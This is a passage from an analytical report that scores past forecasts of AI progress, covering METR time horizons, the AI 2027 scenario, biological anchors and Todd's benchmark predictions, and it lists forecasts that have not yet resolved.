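The scenario looks worse when compared with real work. Naam calculates that its task horizons at 80% reliability are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 114 times as long as those in Google's. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are also too long for the same models, by factors of 33 and 41. The scenario is therefore only about three times above the benchmark trend, or five to six months ahead of it at METR's latest pace. The rest of the gap is the difference between benchmark results and work inside companies, which would affect any forecast of METR's horizon.

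By November 2026, the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had instead underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

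METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, so the model probably underestimated how much AI assistance speeds up research. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible causes but reached no firm conclusion. The size of the error is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3-fold. If AI accounted for 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.24-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

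The oldest forecast in this group, the biological-anchors median of 2050 for transformative AI, has not yet been resolved. Half of the forecast's probability falls before 2050, so even an arrival in the next few years would not refute it outright. One of its inputs already looks wrong. The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given capability every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving time of 8.4 months for language models. The forecast could therefore turn out much too late even if the comparison with the brain is sound.

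### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd scored predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions). Most underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

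Several of the predictions come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
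| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most but still much too low. Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of the predictions assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% after another year and a half, but a score that keeps doubling will reach 32%.

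Both mistakes were in converting time to capability. A change of test might explain Cotra's result but can't explain the FrontierMath one, and larger inference budgets probably don't account for most of it. McFadyen and colleagues found that FrontierMath scores rose about 12 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, going from 32% to 94% through larger inference budgets alone would take more than 100,000 times as many tokens.

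The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

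Forecasts of economic effects have held up better. Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 may even prove too high.

Todd's scoring groups forecasts by who made them, not by method, so it can't show whether forecasters who relied on compute did better than those who relied on release dates.

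### How many independent tests there are

Counting missed forecasts overstates the amount of evidence. Nearly everyone who expected the pace of 2019–2024 to return was too low on METR's time horizon, on the mathematics and programming benchmarks and on AI revenue, and all these misses reflect the same acceleration. If ten forecasters assume a seven-month doubling time and the true figure is 3.6 months, their ten misses show only that the doubling time was shorter than they assumed.

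The forecasts by Cotra and ryan_greenblatt and the early-2026 slowdown forecast also all concern METR's series, so a change in METR's tasks alters the scores of all three.

Forecasts from training compute have been tested the least. Developers have predicted the results of their own training runs well, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's loss, but they knew the compute and controlled the methods. No published forecast that projected industry-wide compute several years ahead and converted it into a time horizon has reached its target date yet.

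### Forecasts still waiting for a result

| Forecast | What it relies on | When results should start to show |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon growth slows as RL takes a large share of compute | RL compute | During 2027 |
| An AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers arrives in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI feedback | By the end of 2027 |
| Two-week horizon around the start of 2028 (ryan_greenblatt) | Release dates | By early 2028 |
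| One-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029 (Whitfill and colleagues) | R&D compute | From about 2028 |
| AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032 (Kwa) | Compute and AI feedback | Early 2030s |

The two-week forecast will probably prove too slow. At METR's latest pace, a 27-hour horizon would grow to 80 hours, or two working weeks, by about May 2027. ryan_greenblatt gave a 25% chance to a faster outcome, a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That required the horizon to double every 96 days, compared with about 110 days at METR's latest pace.

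The dates forecast by Whitfill and colleagues already look too late, but their main claim, that slower growth in compute would proportionally slow growth in the time horizon, has not been tested. Their model and an extrapolation by date predict nearly the same growth until compute growth slows, which they project will happen around 2028. If developers keep up the old pace of investment beyond 2028, the two predictions will remain close, and even a one-month horizon years before 2033 would not show whether capability depends on compute.
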